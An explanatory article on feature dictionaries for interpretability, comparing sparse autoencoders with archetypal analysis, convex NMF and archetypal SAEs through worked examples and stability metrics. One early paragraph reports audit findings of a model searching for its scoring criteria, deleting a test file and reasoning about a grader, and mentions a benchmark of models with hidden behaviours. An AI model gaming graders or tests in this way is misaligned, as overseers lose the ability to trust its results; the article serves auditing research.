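# Should interpretability dictionaries be constrained to lie near real activation data?

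## Feature dictionaries and the question of where atoms may lie

A feature dictionary is a set of vectors, called *atoms*, that researchers use to break a neural network's internal activity into simpler parts. It is a tool of interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent and how they compute. The network's activity at one layer, for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one patch of an image, is a vector of numbers called an *activation*. In Pythia-160m, a small language model that researchers often study, each activation has 768 entries, and nobody can read a meaning off such a list. Researchers use the dictionary to rewrite the activation as a weighted sum of a few atoms. The list of weights, mostly zeros, is the *code*, which a person can read if the atoms correspond to concepts.

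Researchers today usually build a dictionary by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that turns activations into codes and rebuilds the activations from them. Most SAEs do not restrict where their atoms may lie. Other methods, some much older, require every atom to be an observed activation, a weighted average of observed activations, or a point close to such an average. Researchers disagree about whether that requirement gives better dictionaries.

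The answer matters most to people who audit AI models, because they need to know how far they can trust a labelled atom as evidence. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes measuring how strongly SAE atoms fired on training transcripts and flagging the extreme cases for review. An atom labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model was searching a filesystem for the criteria that would decide its score. In another episode, the model deleted a test file, and a different tool indicated that it was reasoning about a grader. Anthropic found no atom for awareness of a grader and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, also gives an AI auditor a list of active atoms with written explanations.

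### Many features in few dimensions

The case for dictionaries rests on a claim about how networks store information. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

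$$x = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots$$

Here the $f$'s are directions and the $s$'s are strengths. A feature is one of these directions in the network, and an atom is the dictionary's estimate of one, although many papers call atoms "SAE features".

The hypothesis has no agreed wording. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional directions from the stricter claim that adding and scaling features must also add and scale their representations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that an activation can be a weighted sum of feature vectors even when a simple linear probe cannot recover each weight.

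A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents features as directions that are nearly perpendicular and so overlap slightly. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. With two dimensions and five rarely active features, their network arranged the five feature directions as a regular pentagon.

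*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calculates the interference between features in the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the direction of feature 1 gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The projections onto the three inactive features are all negative, so a network can easily filter them out. But if features 1 and 3 are active instead, their sum points exactly along the direction of feature 2, with length 0.62, and that activation alone can't show whether features 1 and 3 are active or just feature 2 at lower strength. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time, and a method for undoing it has to prefer explanations with few terms.

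Mathematicians know how to recover a sparse code when the dictionary is known, but the dictionary of a trained network is not, so researchers must infer atoms and codes together from activations alone. This problem is called dictionary learning. Levine notes that classical theorems do determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms, when codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates the second condition. It is therefore an open question whether an SAE's atoms match the network's own features or are just a convenient coordinate system, and the choice of constraints on the atoms may affect the answer.

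### One pass through a TopK SAE

The *TopK SAE* is the version that most comparisons use as their baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed it for language models at OpenAI and trained one with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4. It has two halves. An *encoder* gives each atom a score for the activation and keeps the K largest scores, setting the rest to zero. A *decoder* multiplies each atom by its surviving score and adds up the results. In symbols,

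$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $z$ the code, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $b$ a learned offset. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms.

For example, if an activation is x = (4, 1.5, 3) and the offset is b = (1, 1, 1), subtracting the offset leaves (3, 0.5, 2). The dictionary in this example has four atoms, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the encoder scores each atom by its dot product with what is left. (Gao and colleagues start training with an encoder of this kind, though its weights can later diverge from the atoms.) The scores are 3, 0.5, 2 and 1.9. With K = 2, the encoder keeps only the two highest scores, so the code is (3, 0, 2, 0). The fourth atom overlaps heavily with the third but scores slightly lower, so it is dropped. The decoder returns (1, 1, 1) +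 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 1, 3). The *reconstruction error* is the squared distance between this output and the original activation, here 0.5² = 0.25. Training repeats this process over a vast number of activations and adjusts the encoder, the atoms and the offset to reduce the average error.

A raw error means little without a scale, so papers usually report $R^2$, or explained variance:

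$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over all activations, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. If the mean in the example is (1, 1, 1), its squared distance from the activation is 13.25, and the score for that activation alone is 1 − 0.25/13.25, or about 0.98.

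A high $R^2$ is weak evidence that a dictionary's atoms are right. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary could reach perfect reconstruction with a single active atom per input by having an atom for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Less extreme failures occur in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reached an $R^2$ of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The TopK SAE recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where all features were equally common, so the failure is not universal, but $R^2$ did not reveal it when it occurred.

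### Where an atom may lie

The reconstruction loss evaluates sums of atoms and has no term for where an individual atom lies. A two-dimensional example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose three activations lie at (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 3). Their *convex hull* is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Here it is the filled triangle with those three corners. Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, for example, give (2.75, 1.5), which is inside the triangle. Their *conic hull* drops the requirement that the weights sum to one. It is the infinite wedge from the origin between the rays through (4, 1) and (3, 3). The point (6, 3) is in the wedge but outside the triangle.

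In an *unconstrained dictionary*, an atom may sit at (−1, 2), outside both shapes and far from anything the network produced. Such an atom can still help reconstruct real activations with zero error. For example, 2/9 of it plus 5/9 of an atom at (4, 1) gives exactly (2, 1), a real activation. An *anchored dictionary* rules such an atom out. In the strict form, every atom lies in the triangle, and because TopK codes are nonnegative in practice, every reconstruction lies in the wedge (ignoring any offset). Looser forms allow atoms to lie a limited distance outside the triangle.

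Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, state the two worries that led researchers to this constraint. One is that retraining an SAE on the same data gives different atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had reported the problem in language models, with only 30% of atoms shared across seeds in one large SAE. This makes it awkward to rely on an atom's label in an audit, because the atom may vanish when the random seed changes. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that unstable atoms have little individual effect and reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur. The other worry is that an atom may point where no data lie, like the one at (−1, 2). Fel and colleagues argue that probing such a direction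 may fail to engage any mechanism in the network, so conclusions drawn from it may be artefacts. Their archetypal SAE confines atoms to a convex hull, an idea they take from archetypal analysis, a statistical method of the 1990s.

Superposition is an obvious objection to anchoring. Suppose that two features point along the horizontal and vertical axes, and that they always occur together, each with a strength between 1 and 3. Every activation then falls in the wedge between a slope of 1/3 and a slope of 3. Neither axis is in that wedge, so a strictly anchored dictionary cannot contain either of the true directions, whereas an unconstrained one can. When features seldom appear alone, an atom can be close to the data without being close to any feature. The effect of anchoring also depends on where the origin is. *Centring*, or subtracting the mean activation from every activation, usually leaves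 the data surrounding the origin. The wedge then widens to the whole plane, and anchoring limits an atom's length more than its direction.

### Judging a dictionary

Arguments for anchoring appeal to three different qualities. *Stability* is how closely the final dictionaries from separate training runs agree. *Faithfulness* is how well a dictionary reflects what the network represents and uses. *Human interpretability* is how well a person can understand an atom. A serious test of it checks whether a written description of the atom correctly predicts when it will fire, or what it will do, on examples the describer has not seen. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates claims about meaning from claims about mechanism and warns that an atom's recurrence across runs does not by itself validate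 what it means. A procedure that returned the same arbitrary directions in every run would be perfectly stable but give an auditor no information about the network.

Of the three, stability is the easiest to reduce to a number. The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 7 in one run may correspond to atom 2,041 in another, and a fair comparison has to pair them up first. The usual measure of likeness within a pair is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ of $m$ atoms each, the score is the average similarity under the best possible one-to-one pairing:

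$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The maximum runs over every pairing $\pi$. Fel and colleagues also allow an atom to match the exact opposite of another, which makes no difference in the example below.

Suppose one run produces the atoms a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1), and a second run produces b₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), b₂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b₃ = (0, 0, 1). All six atoms have length 1, so their cosine similarities equal their dot products.

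| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives an average similarity of (0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.73. None of the other five pairings does better, so the stability is 0.73. Pairing a₁ with b₁, its closest counterpart, gives only (0.8 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.60, because it leaves a₂ with b₂, at a similarity of 0. Real dictionaries have far too many pairings to list, so researchers find the best one with a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm.

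Looser measures give the same two dictionaries higher scores. If each atom of the first run is matched to its nearest neighbour in the second, even when two atoms share a neighbour, the average similarity is 0.80. If only the best pair counts, the score is 1, because a₃ and b₃ match perfectly. Some papers instead report a distance, which is one minus the similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), for example, uses the strict matching for final results and the nearest-neighbour version to follow runs during training. On its scale, the two dictionaries above are 0.27 apart under strict matching and 0.20 apart under nearest-neighbour matching.

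Even on the strict score, an average of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms reappeared exactly and half disappeared, which is roughly how Fel and colleagues read it, or that every atom reappeared 60° away from its partner. The score also doesn't account for where the runs started. Two runs that start from the same dictionary and barely move will score close to 1, whether or not the data would have made runs with different starting points converge. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from *stabilization*, the movement of runs that start from different dictionaries toward a common one.

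## Classical factorizations built from observed points

Statisticians were building dictionaries out of observed points long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. Their methods share one template. Stack the data in a matrix $X$, one point per row, and look for codes $Z$ and a dictionary $D$ such that

$$X \approx ZD.$$

Each row of $D$ is an atom, and each row of $Z$ is the code of one data point. The methods usually minimize the *residual sum of squares* (RSS), the total squared distance between the points and their reconstructions. They differ in the restrictions they place on $D$ and $Z$. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) compares many of them by these restrictions, and the table below adapts its scheme.

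| Method | Codes | Atoms | Anchored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1, the rest 0 | cluster means | yes |
| PCA | any sign | perpendicular directions | no |
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | no |
| Semi-NMF | nonnegative | anything | no |
| Convex NMF | nonnegative | weighted averages of data points | yes |
| Separable NMF | nonnegative | data points, up to scale | yes |
| Archetypal analysis | nonnegative, sum to 1 | weighted averages of data points | yes |

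*k-means* sorts the points into groups and represents each point by its group's mean, or centroid. The mean is the position with the smallest total squared distance to the group's points. It is also a weighted average of those points, so k-means needs no added constraint to anchor its centroids to the data.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) lets codes take either sign and requires only that atoms be perpendicular. On centred data, no other dictionary of the same size gives a lower RSS, but the atoms need not resemble anything in the data. *Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994) describes a data set of six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army wanted for designing face masks. The leading PCA patterns matched no possible head. In some of them, the distance between two points on the head was negative.

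*Nonnegative matrix factorization* (NMF) requires the data, codes and atoms to be nonnegative, so atoms can add but never cancel. This keeps atoms in the nonnegative region, but not necessarily near the data. An exact NMF pushes them outward, because the cone they span must contain every data point.

### Archetypal analysis

Cutler and Breiman came to their method through air pollution. The computer models of ozone that they had in mind took about 24 hours to simulate 24 hours, so a project could afford only a few days and had to pick "prototypical" ones. They looked for a small set of pure types, or *archetypes*, with two properties. Every archetype is a weighted average of data points, and every data point is approximately a weighted average of archetypes:

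$$a_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j, \qquad x_i \approx \sum_k z_{ik}\,a_k.$$

The weights $w_{kj}$ for each archetype are nonnegative and sum to one, so every archetype in the dictionary is a weighted average of observed points. The weights $z_{ik}$ for each data point are also nonnegative and sum to one, so each code gives the percentage of each archetype in that point's reconstruction.

For the five points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the best three archetypes are the corners of the triangle, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (1, 1) has weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, because 0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1, 1). The point (2, 1) has weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the RSS is zero. Archetypes describe extremes of the data, whereas centroids describe what is typical. The mean of all five points, for example, is (1.4, 1.2), well inside the triangle. k-means with three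 clusters gives (4, 0), (0, 4) and a centroid at (1, 0.67) for the remaining points, with an RSS of about 2.67.

Finding archetypes is hard because both factors are unknown. If either one is fixed, though, finding the other is an ordinary least-squares problem with constraints, so Cutler and Breiman alternate. Their algorithm starts from randomly chosen data points and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the archetypes fixed and find, for each data point, the closest point in the archetypes' convex hull. Its weights become the new code.
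2. Hold the codes fixed and go through the archetypes one at a time. For archetype $l$, calculate where each data point would need it to be, $v_i = (x_i - \sum_{k \neq l} z_{ik} a_k)/z_{il}$, and average these positions with weights $z_{il}^2$. The new archetype is the point in the data's convex hull closest to that average.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1). The point (0, 4) lies far outside this triangle, and the RSS is 13.0. Only (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 4) use the third archetype, with weights 1, 0.6 and 0.8. To reconstruct these points exactly with those weights, the archetype would have to be at (2, 1), (1.67, 1.67) and (0, 5) respectively. The average of these positions, weighted by the squares of the weights, is (1.3, 2.4). This is inside the data's hull, so the archetype moves there and the RSS falls to 8.1. Recalculating the codes lowers it to 4.25. Further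 rounds move the archetype toward (0, 4).

That outward movement is general. Cutler and Breiman prove that when there is more than one archetype, but fewer than there are data points on the boundary of the data's convex hull, some best solution has all its archetypes on that boundary. If an archetype is in the interior, sliding it directly away from another archetype until it hits the boundary produces a new archetypes' hull that contains the old one, so no data point ends up farther from it. This argument requires a second archetype. With only one, the best choice is the mean.

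Boundary points need not be observed points. With two archetypes, the best pair for the five points above is (3, 0) and (0, 3), neither of which is in the data. This is a counterexample to the remark by Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, that strict archetypes coincide with a subset of the data points. Analysts who need real cases can use *archetypoid analysis*, which requires each archetype to be a single observation (*Subarchetypal Analysis*, 2026).

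The example also shows how analysts choose the number of archetypes. The RSS is 22 with one archetype, 7 with two and 0 with three. Analysts usually plot this curve and stop at the "elbow", where it flattens. Alcacer and colleagues report that no method of choosing is generally accepted. The choice matters because solutions do not nest, so adding an archetype can move the existing ones and change what they mean. Here, going from two archetypes to three moved (3, 0) to (4, 0).

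Archetypes lie at the edge of the data, so one bad measurement can pull an archetype to it. Adding a sixth point at (10, 10) to the example contributes 128 to the RSS if the archetypes stay at the three original corners. Moving the archetype at (0, 0) to (10, 10) cuts the total RSS to 10.5, but that archetype then describes a single outlier. Robust versions of the method give less weight to large residuals but require more computation.

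The most relevant weakness for interpretability is that different starts can give different answers. Cutler and Breiman ran their algorithm from 500 random starts on each of three data sets. On the Swiss heads, it never got stuck in a local minimum with two archetypes, but it got stuck in 27% of runs with three, 51% with four and 73% with five. On temperature profiles from a fusion reactor, it got stuck in 76% of runs with five. The best solution always appeared within the first five starts, so restarting was an easy remedy for them, but it would take a lot of compute for a large SAE. These runs had fully anchored atoms, so confining atoms to the hull does not by itself make a dictionary stable. Alcacer and colleagues add that separate runs can reach similar errors with substantially different archetypes, and they recommend comparing the archetypes themselves across runs.

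### Semi-NMF and convex NMF

SAE input activations usually have both positive and negative entries, which rules out ordinary NMF. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced two variants that accept such data. Both keep the codes nonnegative, but only convex NMF requires the atoms to be convex combinations of data points.

*Semi-NMF* leaves the atoms free. Apart from its offset, its encoder and its limit of K active atoms, a TopK SAE has the same form. For fixed codes, the best semi-NMF dictionary is

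$$D = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top X,$$

provided that the inverse exists. Even these free atoms are therefore linear combinations of data points. What they lack is any limit on the signs and sizes of the weights. In the five-point example, 2 × (0, 4) − (4, 0) = (−4, 8) is a linear combination of observations that lies far from all of them.

*Convex NMF* keeps every atom in the convex hull of the data by setting $D = WX$, where each row of $W$ holds the weights of an average. Unlike archetypal analysis, it does not require a code to sum to one, so reconstructions can reach anywhere in the atoms' conic hull. Two atoms, (4, 0) and (0, 4), are enough to rebuild all five example points exactly. The code of (2, 1) is (0.5, 0.25), and the code of (0, 0) is all zeros. Atoms at (2, 0) and (0, 2) would work equally well with doubled codes, so convex NMF does not generally push atoms out to the boundary.

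Convex NMF is also sensitive to centring, because its codes need not sum to one. Once the five points surround the origin, two atoms are no longer enough. In archetypal analysis the codes do sum to one, so shifting the data shifts the archetypes by the same amount and leaves every weight unchanged.

Ding and colleagues measured how much anchoring increases the residual on a small matrix of seven points in five dimensions. The singular value decomposition, which is the unrestricted optimum, had a residual of 0.27940, compared with 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.30877 for convex NMF. Nearly all of the increase came from restricting the atoms rather than from making the codes nonnegative. But the convex NMF atoms were also closer to the k-means centroids, at a distance of 0.08 after rescaling, compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF.

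Ding and colleagues then used semi-NMF and convex NMF to cluster seven real data sets with known classes. Semi-NMF was more accurate on all seven, usually by a small margin (0.590 against 0.574 on one set, 0.563 against 0.534 on another). Convex NMF gave sparser codes, with 49–64% of entries nonzero, against 82–99.9% for semi-NMF. Ding and colleagues take the centroid-like atoms as evidence of interpretability, but they did not test whether people understood these atoms better. Researchers have since applied both methods to vision models, and semi-NMF to the neurons of language models.

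### Pure samples and uniqueness

If several dictionaries fit the data equally well, an analyst has no reason to think that the one they found contains the true components. Free atoms with nonnegative codes always have this problem, because if one set of atoms fits exactly, any set that spans a wider cone containing the first set fits too.

Requiring the atoms to be nonnegative makes the dictionary unique only for some data. Donoho and Stodden show in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that data with strictly positive entries have many NMFs. For example, atoms at (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the points (1, 1) and (2, 1), but so do atoms at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with codes (0.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.25). Adding (4, 0) and (0, 4) back to the data makes the dictionary unique up to order and scale, because a wedge spanned by nonnegative atoms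 can contain both of these points only if its edges lie on the axes.

The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are *pure samples*, each containing a single component. The *pure-sample condition* requires at least one such point for every component. That is, for every atom $k$, some data point $i$ has $z_{ik} > 0$ and all its other coefficients zero. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the idea comes from the analysis of images taken at many wavelengths, where it meant that each material fills at least one pixel by itself. NMF researchers call the condition *separability*, and *separable NMF* is NMF under this assumption. Every true atom is then in the data, up to scale, so the task reduces to picking out the right points.

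Deciding whether a matrix has an exact NMF of a given size is NP-hard, as Hsu notes in *Non-negative matrix factorization*, but with pure samples a simple greedy procedure works. Javadi and Montanari describe a version for codes that sum to one. It starts with the data point farthest from the origin, then repeatedly adds the point farthest from the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the points already chosen. On the five example points it picks (4, 0), then (0, 4), then (0, 0). If every archetype is in the data and none is redundant, the procedure finds them exactly.

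Donoho and Stodden use "separability" for a condition on the atoms instead of the data points. It requires each part of an image to have a pixel that no other part lights up. They prove that NMF recovers the parts if this holds and the images show the parts in all combinations. Their test set had 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them because the torso was in every image, which violated the conditions.

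*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains a weaker condition, called *sufficiently scattered*, under which no data point has to coincide with an atom. Roughly, the codes must spread widely enough that every component is absent from some data points, but no component has to appear alone. NMF is unique if the codes and the atoms are both sufficiently scattered. Sparse codes often meet this condition, but *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely in practice that both factors will.

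Alcacer and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem that rules out one kind of ambiguity in archetypal analysis, where an analyst could blend the archetypes into a new set and adjust the codes to compensate. One of its conditions is the pure-sample condition, that each archetype has a data point made of it alone. Even when the theorem applies, the algorithm can land in a local minimum. Unique archetypes can also be wrong, because true components that never appear alone can lie outside the data's hull.

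Javadi and Montanari propose a compromise for that case. They minimize

$$\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i \mathrm{dist}^2\big(x_i,\ \mathrm{hull}(A)\big)}_{\text{fit to the data}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_k \mathrm{dist}^2\big(a_k,\ \mathrm{hull}(X)\big)}_{\text{distance of archetypes from the data}},$$

where $A$ is the set of archetypes. At $\lambda = 0$ only the fit matters, and as $\lambda$ grows the solution approaches strict archetypal analysis. In between, archetypes may leave the hull but pay for the distance.

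They tested it on 250 artificial mixtures made from the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin. Every mixture contained at least two of the substances, so there were no pure samples. Ordinary NMF fitted the mixtures almost perfectly but got the spectra wrong. An algorithm that assumes pure samples also got them wrong. The compromise recovered them accurately, even with a little added noise. However, in the noisy tests they set $\lambda$ to roughly minimize the error against the true spectra, which can't be done for a neural network's features because the true features are unknown.

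They also prove a bound on the error in the recovered archetypes. It depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much closer the true archetypes are to the data's hull than any other set that encloses the data. With pure samples, $\alpha$ is 1. It is 0 when two sets are equally close, for example when the data fill a regular hexagon, which a triangle pointing up and a triangle pointing down enclose equally well. If $\alpha$ is positive and the noise is small enough, the squared error in the archetypes is at most a constant times the squared noise divided by $\alpha^2$. The true archetypes may lie outside the data's hull, but the theorem assumes that they are the closest set that explains the data and provides no way to test this assumption.

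It is doubtful how far these results carry over to neural networks. *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* (2021) notes that the pure-sample condition is usually hard to verify on real data. Features that always occur together, like the pair in the previous section, violate it. The uniqueness theorems also concern dictionaries with few atoms. Donoho and Stodden's parts are linearly independent, and Javadi and Montanari's guarantee allows at most one more archetype than there are dimensions. Dictionaries for superposition have many more atoms than dimensions, which can make even the codes ambiguous. For example, if the archetypes are the four corners of a square, the centre is an equal mix of either pair of opposite corners. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they use entirely different archetypes.

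## Archetypal sparse autoencoders and dictionaries of stored activations

Cutler and Breiman could fit archetypes to data from 200 Swiss heads by using the whole data set at every step. A modern vision model produces far too much data for that. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each one, so a single pass through the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet yields more than 250 million activations. Fel and colleagues designed the *archetypal SAE* (A-SAE) to bring archetypal analysis to this scale. It keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE and changes only how the dictionary is represented, so it works with TopK and other kinds of SAE.

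### Building an A-SAE

An ordinary SAE learns every coordinate of every atom directly. An A-SAE learns a recipe for each atom instead:

$$D = WC.$$

The rows of $C$ are reference points from the data, usually centroids, and they never change. Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one atom. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the atom is a weighted average of the reference points and lies in their convex hull. Training goes as follows:

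1. Run k-means on the activations and stack the centroids in $C$.
2. Start $W$ as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first atom is then the first centroid, the second atom is the second centroid, and so on. The encoder starts with random weights.
3. Encode a batch of activations, rebuild them from the atoms and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Adjust $W$ and the encoder by gradient descent to reduce the error.
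5. Set any negative entries of $W$ to zero, divide each row by its sum, and return to step 3 with a new batch.

Step 5 is necessary because gradient descent can produce weights that violate the constraint. Suppose six activations lie at (4, 0), (4, 2), (0, 4), (2, 4), (6, 5) and (6, 7). With three clusters, k-means groups them in pairs, with centroids (4, 1), (1, 4) and (6, 6). The first atom starts at (4, 1), with weights (1, 0, 0). If a later update leaves its weights at (0.9, −0.1, 0.3), step 5 changes them to (0.9, 0, 0.3) and then to (0.75, 0, 0.25). This puts the atom at 0.75 × (4, 1) + 0.25 × (6, 6) = (4.5, 2.25). Step 5 is a quick repair rather than an exact projection, which would give the closest valid weights, (0.8, 0, 0.2).

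All runs share one set of centroids. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs therefore start from the same dictionary, which complicates any claim about stability.

### Choosing the reference points

Fel and colleagues first write the dictionary as $D = WA$, where $A$ contains every activation. Their standard dictionary for DINOv2 has 3,840 atoms, five for each of the 768 dimensions. With 250 million activations, $W$ would need 960 billion weights, and every training step would need access to all the activations. They use 32,000 centroids instead, which reduces $W$ to about 123 million weights, still far more than the 2.9 million numbers in an unconstrained dictionary of the same size.

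A smaller set of points has the same convex hull as the full data if it includes every corner of that hull. But finding the corners is intractable in 768 dimensions. The set might not be much smaller either, since nearly every point in a high-dimensional random cloud is a corner of its hull.

Fel and colleagues therefore compared five ways of reducing the data, using a strict A-SAE on DINOv2:

- k-means, which keeps the centroids;
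- a convex hull computed after projecting the activations onto their ten leading principal components;
- local outlier factor, which looks for points that are unusual compared with their neighbours;
- isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest;
- a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the dense regions.

k-means gave the best results, and they used it in their main experiments. It is an odd fit with the method's name, though. Archetypal analysis looks for extremes, and a centroid averages them away. In the six-point example, the activation (4, 0) is a corner of the data's hull, but the wedge that the centroids span begins at the ray through (4, 1). The closest a strict A-SAE can get to (4, 0), ignoring any offset, is (3.76, 0.94), with a squared error of 0.94. A larger number of smaller clusters would reduce this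 loss. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the method, acknowledge that centroids lose some coverage of the data but consider the stability worth it.

### Relaxing the hull

The *relaxed archetypal SAE* (RA-SAE) gives each atom some room to leave the hull:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta.$$

Row $i$ of $\Lambda$ is a displacement added to atom $i$, and the relaxation bound $\delta$ limits its length. $\Lambda$ starts at zero, so an RA-SAE begins with the same atoms as an A-SAE. Training then adjusts $\Lambda$ along with $W$ and the encoder, and the code shrinks any row longer than $\delta$ to length $\delta$.

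With $\delta = 1$, the atom at (4, 1) can move to (4, 0), and the error on that activation disappears. The atom leaves the hull of the centroids but stays in the hull of the data. The relaxation is meant to allow such moves, to make up for corners that k-means missed. But the same bound also allows a worse move, to (5, 1), which is outside both hulls.

A larger $\delta$ therefore allows lower reconstruction error but weakens the guarantee that atoms resemble the data. When $\delta$ is zero, the model is a strict A-SAE. If $\delta$ is large enough, the bound has no effect and the model can learn any dictionary that an ordinary SAE can. Fel and colleagues report that a small relaxation was enough to match a TopK SAE's reconstruction error on DINOv2, while their stability score stayed high.

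No single value of $\delta$ worked best everywhere. One test measures how closely the atoms match the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes, with 1 being a perfect match. For the vision model ConvNeXt with 512 atoms, $\delta = 1$ scored 0.12, worse than the strict A-SAE (0.22) and even the TopK SAE (0.17). With 32,000 atoms, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the strict A-SAE. For ResNet50, $\delta = 1$ was the best setting at every dictionary size.

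How tightly $\delta$ constrains the dictionary also depends on the scale of the activations. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data to give each coordinate a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A typical DINOv2 activation then has a length of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so $\delta = 1$ allows a displacement of roughly 4% of that length. But Brzozowski and Chung found no standardization in the public code. On unstandardized activations, the same $\delta$ could be a much tighter or looser limit.

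The paper and its code give different bounds. The text requires $\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta$, which limits the squared norm of the whole matrix, so all atoms share one limit. The code instead limits the unsquared norm of each row, so each atom has its own. Even for a single atom, the two bounds differ unless $\delta$ is 0 or 1. At $\delta = 0.01$, the text would allow a displacement of 0.1, but the code allows only 0.01. Brzozowski and Chung state the bound per atom and without the square, as in the formula above, which matches the published code.

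### Half of archetypal analysis

An A-SAE keeps only one of the two requirements of archetypal analysis. Its atoms must be weighted averages of data points, but its codes need not sum to one, so the coefficients can be of any size and can't be read as percentages. For example, an atom at (4, 1) with a coefficient of 2 rebuilds the activation (8, 2), which is twice as far from the origin.

Dropping the sum-to-one rule for codes also means that atoms are no longer pushed toward the boundary, because Cutler and Breiman's proof that archetypes belong there depends on that rule. An A-SAE atom can stay in the middle of a cluster, where it starts, because a larger coefficient can scale it to reconstruct activations farther out. "Archetype" is a misleading name for such an atom, which may well represent a typical activation rather than an extreme one.

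The A-SAE is closer to convex NMF, which has the same kind of atoms and the same freedom in the size of its codes. The A-SAE adds a sparsity limit and a learned encoder. Convex NMF optimizes its codes for the data at hand, whereas the A-SAE's encoder estimates them in one pass. The encoder is much faster on new activations, but its codes may not be the best ones for the dictionary. Like convex NMF, the A-SAE is also sensitive to centring.

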